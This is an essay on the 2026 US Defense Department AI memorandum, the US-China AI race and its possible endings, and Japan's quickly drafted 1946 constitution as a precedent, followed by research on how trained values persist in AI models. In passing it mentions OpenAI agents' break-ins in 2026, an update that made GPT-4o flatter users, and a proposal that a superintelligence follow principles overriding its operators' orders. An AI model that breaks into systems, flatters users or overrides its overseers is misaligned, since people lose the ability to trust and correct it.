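The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, has no expiry date. Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the six-page memorandum to the Pentagon's leaders and military commanders on 9 January 2026. In it he calls military AI a race, refers to the department's "wartime footing" and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He does not rely on a declared emergency, so Congress has no declaration to vote on and the president has none to renew each year.

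### What Hegseth ordered

Most of the memorandum is about getting AI into use quickly. Hegseth started seven "pace-setting projects". One develops AI agents for planning campaigns and striking targets, and another gives commercial models to the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff. Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month.

Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. In the speech announcing it, he said the department would treat such barriers as operational risks (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He counts testing and certification among these barriers, along with rules on hiring, contracting and data. Testing is how the department would find out that a model behaves badly, so waiving a testing requirement leaves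 officials knowing less about what they have bought.

The department's chief digital and AI office must put the newest models into service within 30 days of their public release because, Hegseth argues, the military can't work with models that are months old. If a developer rewrites its principles and trains a new model on them, soldiers could be using that model a month after its release.

Two further orders concern value-setting directly. In the first, Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's contracts for AI services. These terms remove the developer's own usage rules and leave the law as the only limit, and the department was soon in a dispute with Anthropic over them. The second order affects training, because it bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It also gave the chief digital and AI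 office 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", which officials will use in deciding what to buy. A developer that wants these contracts has to post-train a model that passes, or make a separate version for the government.

One office therefore had three months to decide what counts as an objective answer, and the public text provides for no consultation with Congress or outside experts. This fits the concentration prediction, with deadlines as the cause. The memorandum does spread some authority, since Hegseth wants small teams to compete and ordinary staff to experiment, but a few people now make the decisions about limits.

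Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk or define alignment. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, take him to mean alignment between humans and AI. They are probably right, because the next paragraph of the memorandum is about AI models. But elsewhere he uses the word for policies that agree with one another, so he could conceivably mean that offices needn't wait for each other.

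### Wartime laws that said when they would stop

Hegseth expects the race to last "for the foreseeable future", and he names no condition under which the department would return to ordinary rules. (The memorandum has a classified annex, which could contain one.)

In the Second World War, Congress was more specific about when emergency powers would end. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 let Roosevelt reorganise federal agencies and award contracts without following the usual contracting laws, a larger power than the Barrier Removal Board has. Those powers were to expire six months after the war, unless the president or Congress ended them sooner. The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 was set to expire on 30 June 1943, and it also let the president or both houses of Congress end the controls earlier. Congress extended the act several times, and Truman lifted most of the remaining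 price controls in November 1946.

Neither clause was a strong guarantee, because the legal state of war outlasted the fighting by years and Congress could move the date. But unlike Hegseth's officials, the officials working under those clauses knew which event or date to look for.

The secretary's memorandum is easier to cancel than a statute or a national emergency, since his successor could withdraw it with a signature. But it is doubtful that a new administration would do so, because both parties talk about an AI race. Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warning that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

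### A decisive lead

President Trump evidently expects the AI race to have a winner. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters in November 2026, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper that opposes racing, gives the clearest account of what such a victory would require. It discusses artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if military capability jumped suddenly, because rivals could match or attack a project that advanced gradually. The system would also have to prevent rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former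 OpenAI researcher, expects an advantage on this scale. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped in 2024 that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", though he has since called for a slower pace.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear deterrence will survive. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its systems off computer networks, and the attacker could never rehearse under real conditions.

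That last point also makes a decisive lead hard to recognise. A government that believed it had one could confirm this only by attacking or by making a threat that the other side took seriously. Arbel and Tokson similarly conclude that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission, an ending that would look much like a war.

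Leads in performance are easier to measure, and for a time they shrank quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford's figures for a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The top American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. Part of the drop on MMLU probably reflects the test itself, since models scoring near the maximum have little room to differ. These figures also stop in early 2025, so they don't show who leads now.

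After the September 2026 summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). That belief affects when the race ends more than the size of the gap does, because a competitor that expects to catch up keeps racing.

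### A verified agreement

The two governments have at least begun to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. At the summit that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold further talks. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

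The channel needs a lot of work before anyone can use it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, one investor asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides use the November talks to define a major risk and settle which incidents they must report, how fast, and what happens if one of them fails to.

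Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, but no written statement from the talks contains this. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Just before that date, Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments move on to discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

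All this is progress on managing accidents, but none of it limits how fast either country develops AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's view that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, in which American laboratories had to keep their lead. Similarly, during the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed on their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, but remained rivals until about 1990. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

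An agreement would be the easiest ending to recognise, if each side could check on the other. In their paper for the RAND and Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that they could. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and run through the whole economy. Inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think superintelligence is different, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no civilian business would depend on superintelligence until the project succeeded.

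Their distinction has become harder to draw. The companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell AI models to the public, and an inspector counting data centres could not easily tell a training run for a commercial product from a forbidden one. A cap on the size of all training runs would avoid this problem but would restrict the commercial industry that both governments want to promote.

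### A plateau or a disaster

Arbel and Tokson note that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that AI models' performance has risen in proportion to the logarithm of the resources developers put in, so each equal gain requires a multiple of the resources used for the last. They mention this to cast doubt on the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an explosive rate. They don't predict that progress will stop, but this pattern is a reason to think it might.

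Nobody could be sure of a plateau until it had lasted for years. One method can stall and another can replace it, as in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 showed that models do better if they work through a problem at length before answering. Even a plateau in capability might not end the race. Companies would still compete over price and reliability. Hegseth measures progress partly by how fast the department deploys models and how many people use them, and both could rise for a decade even if the models did not improve.

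A disaster would at least be easy to recognize. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that AI mistakes would keep costing lives "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Miles Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that companies and countries are rushing and cutting corners in ways that could lead to catastrophe.

Whether people would then reconsider the race would depend on whom they blamed. According to Frudd, Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A disaster that Americans traced to China would strengthen that argument. One caused by an American company might weaken it. But the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 led to temporary pauses at the companies and an incident channel between governments, and officials were still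 talking about winning in November.

### The case for urgency

There is a serious argument for Hegseth's ranking of the two risks, although he doesn't spell it out. A country can retrain a badly aligned model, but it may not be able to recover if a rival's lead becomes permanent.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this reasoning with numbers before they argue against it. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which American officials consider just as bad because China would either lose control of it or use it to dominate. A government that cares most about its own survival will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% risk, even though losing control would endanger all of humanity.

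The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for speed on grounds that don't depend on beating anyone. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before very capable AI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got and may misjudge them. A faster and more open race, she argues, would shorten that period. But Hegseth doesn't describe an open race, and competitors who fear losing have good reason to hide what they know. The editors of the collection raise the same doubt.

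### Two replies that start from opposite assumptions

*The Manhattan Trap* mainly argues that the assumptions that make racing look necessary also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could cancel a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. A decisive advantage also requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave developers the least time to work out how to control the system. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman add that such a system should follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, and that a fast and secret project leaves no time for the public to help choose those principles.

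They also dispute that the 20% in the example is fixed. China may race mainly because it expects America to. They model this as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Then the average payoffs are:

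Hold back: 10*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 10*p*

Race: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, inspections could be quite unreliable and still make holding back the better choice.

The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is 2 here. If it were 9, a government would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival was holding back for holding back to be the better choice. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the other side does. People who think the winner takes everything are in effect choosing a number above 10. So the dispute is more about what winning alone would be worth, given the chances of war, loss of control and a coup at home, than about whether China can be trusted.

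Katzke and Futerman grant for the sake of argument that a country could gain a lasting lead in AI, but Arbel and Tokson think this is unlikely because knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Four months after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, although OpenAI had revealed little about its methods. Knowing that the approach worked was enough to redirect other developers' research. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own.

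Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. Western countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, where success depends on factories and on skills that nobody can download. They also accept that an AI able to improve itself could give its owner a lasting lead if the gains compounded fast enough. As frontier AI comes to depend more on chips and electricity, its advances may leak to competitors less than they did in 2024. Their description of the race fits methods better than hardware.

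They also argue that talk of a race helps create one. Each government sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more in response, and the increase then looks like proof that the threat was real. This is the security dilemma, familiar from the study of arms races. It would explain why the race has no natural end, since neither side is aiming at a target it could reach.

Hegseth's position has a problem whether or not a lead in AI can be decisive. If it can, the race has an end and speed may matter, but an imperfectly aligned system could also cause irreversible harm, and the winner would be fixing values chosen in a hurry. If it can't, a few months' delay does little harm, because the leader would soon have lost the advantage anyway. The race could then go on indefinitely, and a rule to treat every trade-off as if the country were at war would become the ordinary way of governing. The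 argument for haste depends on a decisive lead being possible, but a race "for the foreseeable future" sounds more like one that no lead can settle.

### Deregulation for the sake of security

Abiri asks whether giving up safety rules would make a country safer, leaving aside whether "race" is the right word. He calls the policy the Regulation Sacrifice and finds three assumptions in it: that a burst of speed will produce a durable lead, that the rules slow developers enough to matter, and that the security of being first will exceed the new dangers that lightly supervised AI creates.

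Abiri's evidence on the first assumption is the closing gap between American and Chinese models. On the second, he argues that clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty, but much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, so this too is an argument from analogy. Cleaner production can save a factory money on fuel and materials, but it isn't obvious what a developer would save by spending three months testing a model for dangerous behaviour. Abiri is more convincing on the third assumption. Rules that keep a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protect the country that adopts them, whoever is ahead. If rivals can copy a model within months, they also copy any dangerous abilities its developer left in.

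He also describes how competition changed Chinese policy. In July 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, along with an accuracy requirement that companies could hardly have met. It kept the security assessments and the rule that AI services must adhere to "core socialist values". Hegseth's memorandum similarly reduces procedural checks and adds a government standard for what models may say. In both countries officials gave up time-consuming steps but kept or increased their say over values. If that holds more widely, a race won't leave value-setting entirely to the companies.

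### What "deliberate afterwards" would mean

People often promise that there will be time to reconsider hasty decisions once the race is over. The wait depends on the chance that the race ends in any given year. Nobody knows that chance, but suppose it is a constant 5%. The chance that the race is still running after ten years is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the mean wait is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years.

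| Chance of ending each year | Mean wait | Still running after 10 years | Still running after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 20 years | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 10 years | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 5 years | 11% | 1% |

The United States fought in the Second World War for less than four years. For the AI race to end that soon on average, its chance of ending in any given year would have to be above 25%, which is hard to believe because each of the four possible endings looks unlikely.

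Assuming that the race has the same chance of ending every year is a simplification. It implies that after ten years the mean wait is still another twenty. A long war probably becomes more likely to end as armies run out of soldiers and money, and an AI race could too if investors lose patience. But the offices and suppliers that form around a race have reasons to keep it going.

Over twenty years, a developer that releases a new model every six months will train forty of them before the promised deliberation starts. Some ways the race could end would also make the deliberation pointless. Suppose the 5% consists of two percentage points for an agreement and one each for a decisive lead, a plateau and a disaster. Then in one case out of five, the race ends because somebody has won it, and the winner's systems already run on values that a few people chose under pressure.

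Officials could avoid the wait by setting a review date in advance. The 1942 act that authorized price controls was due to expire in the middle of the war unless Congress renewed it, so Congress reconsidered the controls before victory. The Pentagon's benchmarks for objectivity could likewise expire after a year, or after a set number of new models, unless Congress renewed them.

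## Japan's postwar constitution: values written in a week that lasted

Review dates matter most if people usually regret hurried decisions. Japan's constitution is the clearest case of a country keeping the result of one. About two dozen Americans drafted it in secret in little more than a week in February 1946, to finish before a rival authority could interfere, and eighty years later Japan had not amended it.

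### Nine days in February 1946

Japan had surrendered the previous August. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Allied occupation, was short of time. A Far Eastern Commission of eleven Allied countries, including the Soviet Union, would start work on 26 February and have a say over constitutional reform. On 1 February Courtney Whitney, the head of MacArthur's Government Section, advised him that headquarters could revise the constitution itself if it acted before the commission settled its policy. The National Diet Library's *Courtney Whitney's Memorandum Regarding Constitutional Reform, February 1, 1946* treats that day as the turning point.

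On the same day, the Mainichi Shimbun newspaper published a leaked draft by the Japanese government's committee and criticised it as too conservative. According to the National Diet Library, this was the more liberal of the committee's two drafts.

On 3 February MacArthur gave Whitney three points that a new constitution had to include. The emperor would have only the powers the constitution gave him, the aristocracy would lose its privileges, and Japan would renounce war, "even for preserving its own security" (National Diet Library, *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander*). Whitney's staff started the next day, under orders to keep the work secret and put it before everything else. The National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft* describes eight committees, each with its own subject, and a steering committee that combined their work into 92 articles. Three people wrote the chapter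 on civil rights, including Beate Sirota, who was 22 and had grown up in Tokyo.

MacArthur's staff had earlier work to draw on. Washington had sent him its guidelines for constitutional reform in January, and the staff had studied a draft by a private group of Japanese scholars who wanted a purely ceremonial emperor.

The drafters disagreed about how far to bind later generations. The National Diet Library's *Original drafts of committee reports* required three-quarters of the Diet, the Japanese parliament, to approve any amendment. Another provision would have barred all future amendments that limited the freedoms in the text. MacArthur was in a great hurry to set Japan's values, but he refused to make them permanent. He approved the draft on condition that his staff remove the ban, as the National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* explains.

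Whitney delivered the draft to two ministers on 13 February, at a meeting his officers described in the National Diet Library's *Record of Events on 13 February 1946*. He called the Japanese committee's proposal "wholly unacceptable" and gave the ministers about forty minutes to read the American one. While waiting in the garden, he told one of their aides that he was "enjoying the warmth of atomic energy". He then told the ministers that MacArthur did not require them to accept the draft, but would put its principles before the public himself if they refused. He argued that accepting it would protect the emperor from Allies who wanted to investigate him as a war criminal, and that it was the conservatives' last chance to stay in power. Whitney was willing to negotiate over details. When one minister objected to a single-chamber parliament, Whitney promised to consider the point, and the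 Japanese eventually got a second, elected chamber.

The cabinet in effect accepted the draft on 22 February, three days before ministers received the complete text. After an all-night session with the Americans, the government published an outline on 6 March as its own work. The National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government* says that this surprised Washington and angered the Far Eastern Commission, and that MacArthur refused the commission's request to postpone the April election to give voters time to consider the draft.

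MacArthur's reasoning resembles the argument that AI developers must settle their systems' values before a rival does. But the commission was made up of allies with a recognised right to be consulted, and much of the urgency came from MacArthur's wish to avoid their supervision.

### What the Diet changed

In April Japan elected a new lower house, with women voting for the first time. The government submitted the constitution to the Diet on 20 June. A subcommittee negotiated revisions in private for nearly four weeks, and the lower house then passed the revised bill by 421 votes to 8, according to the National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet*. The Diet gave its final approval on 7 October, 109 days after the bill was submitted. The emperor promulgated the constitution on 3 November 1946, and it took effect on 3 May 1947.

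The Diet changed the draft substantially. The National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* lists a clearer statement that the people are sovereign, a right to a decent livelihood, compensation for people wrongly imprisoned, and a rule that the prime minister must be a member of the Diet. MacArthur's headquarters had the Japanese make some of these changes to fit principles that the Far Eastern Commission had adopted in July.

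Hitoshi Ashida's committee made a small but important change to Article 9, in which Japan renounces war and promises never to maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". The committee put the words "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" before the ban on armed forces. In September the Chinese delegation to the commission warned that Japan might now form an army for purposes such as self-defence and claim that the ban did not cover it. According to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries*, the commission then insisted that every minister be a civilian.

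### Why nobody has amended it

Article 96 explains much of why the constitution has lasted. According to Jones in *Amendments (Article 96)*, an amendment needs two-thirds of all the members of each house and then a majority in a referendum. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the period since 1955, has wanted to revise the constitution since the party was founded. But in 1956 the Socialists and their allies won enough upper-house seats to block amendments, and Japan had no law for holding the referendum until 2007. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *What is the True Value of the Constitution of Japan?* adds that the LDP has doubted it could win a referendum.

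In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe tried to change the amendment rule so that simple majorities in both houses would be enough to call a referendum. *Behind Moves to Revise Article 96* calls this the first priority in his plans for the constitution. He dropped the idea after even some supporters of revising Article 9 objected.

The amendment rule explains why opponents of the constitution failed, but not why they were so few at the start. The Far Eastern Commission had accepted the constitution on condition that the commission and the Diet review the text between one and two years after it took effect. MacArthur wrote to Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida about this in January 1947, and Yoshida did little more than acknowledge the letter. According to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan*, the commission did not announce the review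 until March 1948. A few officials and Diet members then wanted to go ahead with it, but the public showed little interest and nothing came of it.

Official persuasion may have contributed to this contentment. Under American pressure, a Constitution Popularization Society spent a year promoting the text in nearly every medium, and occupation censors stopped newspapers from reporting who had written it. But the occupation ended in 1952, and persuasion from the 1940s can't explain the decades of support that followed.

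Many groups also gained from the constitution. Conservatives kept the emperor and their place in government. The conservative Yoshida was prime minister for about seven of the nine years after 1945. In 1951 he cited Article 9 when the Americans pressed him to build a large army, which he thought Japan could not afford. Women gained equality in marriage, and unions gained the right to bargain. The Socialists got a popular cause that they could defend with only a third of the seats in one house.

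The amendment rule now faces its most serious test. In February 2026 the LDP won 316 of the 465 lower-house seats, the first time since the war that one party had won two-thirds of them. But the ruling coalition lacks even a majority in the 248-member upper house, where an amendment would need 166 votes. Japan Today's *Takaichi to push constitutional reform with new supermajority in Diet* quotes a political scientist who thinks supporters of revision could reach that number in 2028.

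Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants a proposal to amend the constitution "in sight" by her party's convention in February 2027. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that the coalition parties disagree about Article 9. Her party, the LDP, would keep the present wording and add a mention of the armed forces, while its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, would delete the second paragraph and establish a national defence force. The parties have made more progress on an emergency clause, so the constitution's first amendment may create an emergency power. A lower-house panel took up a draft outline of the clause in May 2026. The clause could let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law after a large disaster or an armed attack.

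The debate is now also about haste. At an upper-house meeting in early November 2026, one LDP member called it "extremely abnormal" that the public had never voted on revision, and a Communist member called it unacceptable to rush the discussion because the prime minister had asked for it, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). A 2025 Kyodo poll found the public evenly split on revising Article 9. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era*, finds that voters broadly support a stronger military but don't share the ruling party's view that Article 9 must change to allow one. The constitution was still unamended in late November.

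### How Japan acquired armed forces under Article 9

Voters can hold both opinions because Japan already has one of the world's better-equipped militaries. The text of Article 9 has not changed since 1947, but governments have reinterpreted it.

MacArthur had wanted Japan to give up war even in self-defence. His staff dropped the ban on self-defence from their draft, but in June 1946 Yoshida still told the Diet that Japan was renouncing even wars of self-defence. Four years later the Korean War began, and MacArthur ordered the government to form a "police reserve" of 75,000 men to replace the American troops he was sending to Korea. This force became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. The government argued that Japan, like every state, had a right to defend itself, and that the minimum force needed to do so was not "war potential". The Chinese delegation had predicted the outcome correctly,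 although Japanese governments have not officially relied on Ashida's phrase.

The courts did little to stop this. In 1959 the Supreme Court recognised Japan's right of self-defence and said that judges should generally leave the security treaty with the United States to the political branches. A district court declared the Self-Defense Forces unconstitutional in 1973, but a higher court overturned the ruling, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the forces are constitutional. The prediction that courts will defer to the political branches holds here long after the war.

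In 2014 Abe's cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 again. For decades governments had said that it ruled out collective self-defence, the use of force to help another country under attack. The cabinet now allowed this if the attack threatened Japan's own survival, no other means would work, and Japan used no more force than necessary. Abe had already replaced the head of the office that advises the cabinet on constitutional questions with a diplomat who favoured the change. In June 2015 three constitutional scholars, including one the LDP had invited, told a Diet commission that the legislation to carry out the decision was unconstitutional. The Diet passed it in September.

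Reinterpretation let Japan avoid choosing between a literal reading of Article 9 and a new constitution. It also let a cabinet make alone a change that Article 96 seems to reserve for two-thirds of both houses and a referendum. Sakaiya's subtitle calls for amending Article 9 "to defend constitutionalism", and there is a good argument for this. If a government can read a ban on armed forces as permission to have them, citizens have reason to wonder whether it will keep its other promises.

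West Germany, like Japan, rearmed within about a decade of defeat, but it did so openly, by amending its constitution. Its Basic Law of 1949 also dates from an Allied occupation, but parliament can amend it by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, without a referendum. Parliament did so in 1956 to provide for new armed forces, and has passed more than sixty amendments in all. Japan's stricter amendment rule did not prevent rearmament, but it meant that the change happened through interpretation, with less of a say for the public.

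### Occupation reforms that Japan partly undid

The occupation authorities rushed their other reforms just as much, and several did not last. In 1945 four family-owned groups, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, dominated much of Japanese banking and heavy industry. The authorities dissolved the holding companies through which the families controlled the groups. A law of December 1947 then allowed the authorities to split up other large firms, and officials soon listed 325 as candidates.

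By 1948 Washington wanted a prosperous Japan as an ally against communism, and American critics attacked the programme as ruinous. The occupation split only 11 of the 325 firms. The Diet loosened the antimonopoly law in 1949 and 1953, and companies from the old groups bought shares in one another and gathered around the groups' banks. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which the occupation had split into three in 1950, was a single company again by 1964. However, the founding families never regained control.

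| Reform | What it took to undo | Who would have lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses and a referendum | Women, unions, the political left, conservatives who opposed a large army | Text unamended, Article 9 reinterpreted |
| Transfer of farmland to tenants | An ordinary law | Millions of new owners | Lasted |
| Break-up of industrial groups | Occupation policy or an ordinary law | Smaller competitors and consumers | Partly reversed from 1948 |
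| Ban on about 200,000 people from public life | An administrative order | The people who had taken their posts | Almost entirely lifted by 1952 |
| Separate police forces for towns | An ordinary law | Towns, many of which could not afford them | Reversed in 1954 |

Land reform is the most informative row in the table. Tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's farmland before the reform and about a tenth afterwards. Any later Diet could have reversed it by a simple majority, but no party wanted to take land from millions of voters. This suggests that a reform with enough beneficiaries can last without a special amendment rule. No reform in the table had both a strong amendment rule and few beneficiaries, so the comparison can't show how long Article 96 would have protected an unpopular constitution.

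### What this does to the correction prediction

Japan had a formal chance to correct its constitution when it came due for review in 1948 and 1949, but hardly anyone wanted to. People may leave a hasty decision uncorrected simply because they like it.

The changes Japan did make fit poorly with the prediction that countries correct emergency decisions once they feel safe. Rearmament and the rescue of the large companies happened because the Cold War had replaced the old danger. The changes also came quickly. The Americans abandoned most of the corporate break-up within about two years of the 1947 law, whereas survivors of the internment waited 46 years for an apology. Officials who reverse a policy because of a new threat are also deciding under pressure, so there is no particular reason to expect the second decision to be wiser than the first.

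The prediction leaves out one form of correction, reinterpretation. A constitution has no effect until legislators, officials and judges apply it, whereas a trained AI model applies its values itself. Each time people apply a constitution, they can adjust its meaning to circumstances its authors did not foresee. Japan could live with a text written in nine days partly because people kept deciding what it required. Those people were mostly cabinet lawyers, so this flexibility gave the executive more power.

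A sceptic can fairly object that Japan is only one case, which people cite because it turned out well. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) finds that at least half of the national constitutions written since 1789 were gone within twenty years. American occupiers also imposed a constitution on Haiti in 1918, with a clause allowing foreigners to own land, and Haiti replaced it in 1932. Japan's example disproves the claim that hastily written values always fail, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Long debate doesn't guarantee that a constitution will last either. Spain's elected assembly spent months debating the liberal constitution of 1812 during the war against Napoleon, and that constitution survived barely two years, as *Japan's Constitution* (2019) points out. Comparing the occupation's five reforms in Japan provides stronger evidence,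 because the same people imposed all of them in a hurry, and the ones that lasted benefited large numbers of Japanese people.

The Diet supplied only some of the deliberation that the drafters had skipped, so the constitution was still partly a hasty decision. The Diet took 109 days, a respectable time for a legislature, and the elected house added important rights. But its members worked under an occupying army, headquarters reviewed their amendments, and they could not reject MacArthur's basic principles. The Diet had very little influence over those principles, though it had real influence over how the constitution would put them into practice.

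A slower process probably would not have served the public better either. The Japanese government's committee had spent more than three months on proposals that would have left sovereignty with the emperor. The American draft was closer to what many Japanese outside the government wanted, and that probably mattered more than how quickly Whitney's staff wrote it.

The Diet's amendments limit how far the precedent extends to AI. Whitney's staff wrote their draft quickly, but eight months passed before the final vote, and elected representatives changed the draft during that time. A developer could claim the same justification for principles written in a week only if people outside the company had a chance to amend them before it trained a model on them.

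## How long values trained into AI models last

Japan's constitution lasted partly because it was hard to amend. A trained AI model has no amendment rule, and its developer can replace it without asking anybody.

Values trained into an AI model can last in four ways. They can stay in a single model as long as nobody changes its weights. They can also withstand further training, pass into the developer's later models, or survive because institutions rely on how the model behaves. A value may last in one of these ways but not the others. For example, an old model on a researcher's hard disk keeps its values even if every newer model has different ones.

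### Models whose weights stay the same

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied without error. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Someone could in principle run one of these models decades from now and get the same kinds of answers.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, because anyone may already have a copy. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested two such models, Meta's Llama 3.1 from July 2024 and a Mistral model from December 2023. Both were old by the industry's standards when the paper appeared in September 2026, but neither company could have withdrawn its model. But anyone with a copy can also retrain it, so publishing the weights makes a model permanent without protecting its values.

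A model's behavior can change even if its weights don't. Companies that build on a model steer it with a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. Barreto and colleagues measured how well this works in content moderation. They first had each model decide, without a policy, whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts. They then gave it a more permissive or more restrictive policy. The table shows how often each model changed its decision when the policy required it to.

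| Material | Model | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claims | Llama | 69.4% | 10.2% |
| Medical claims | Mistral | 80.0% | 67.4% |
| Possible hate speech | Llama | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Possible hate speech | Mistral | 73.4% | 58.1% |

The instructions never worked completely. When the policy required Llama to remove unproven medical claims, the model changed only about one in ten of the decisions it should have changed. Barreto and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier training still constrains the model, which usually assigned a high probability to the decision it kept. But these models are small, and a small model may assign a high probability to a decision because it has misjudged whether a claim is proven, so some of the apparent persistence of earlier training could be a lack of ability.

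Most people use models that run on the developer's computers, and developers replace those models quickly. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 four months later. Anthropic published the safety report for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Developers also rewrite the principles behind their models. Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, several times since May 2024.

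Saved weights can even speed up a correction. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and within four days it had restored an earlier version. A wartime government could not return its army or public opinion to the previous week's state in this way.

### What further training changes

A developer that dislikes a model's values usually trains the model further instead of starting again. How well this works depends on when the model acquired the values.

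Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (individual weights) through post-training. They saved copies along the way and put 550 questions to each, on eleven topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers defined the drift on a stance as the change in its average probability:

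drift = probability after training − probability before training

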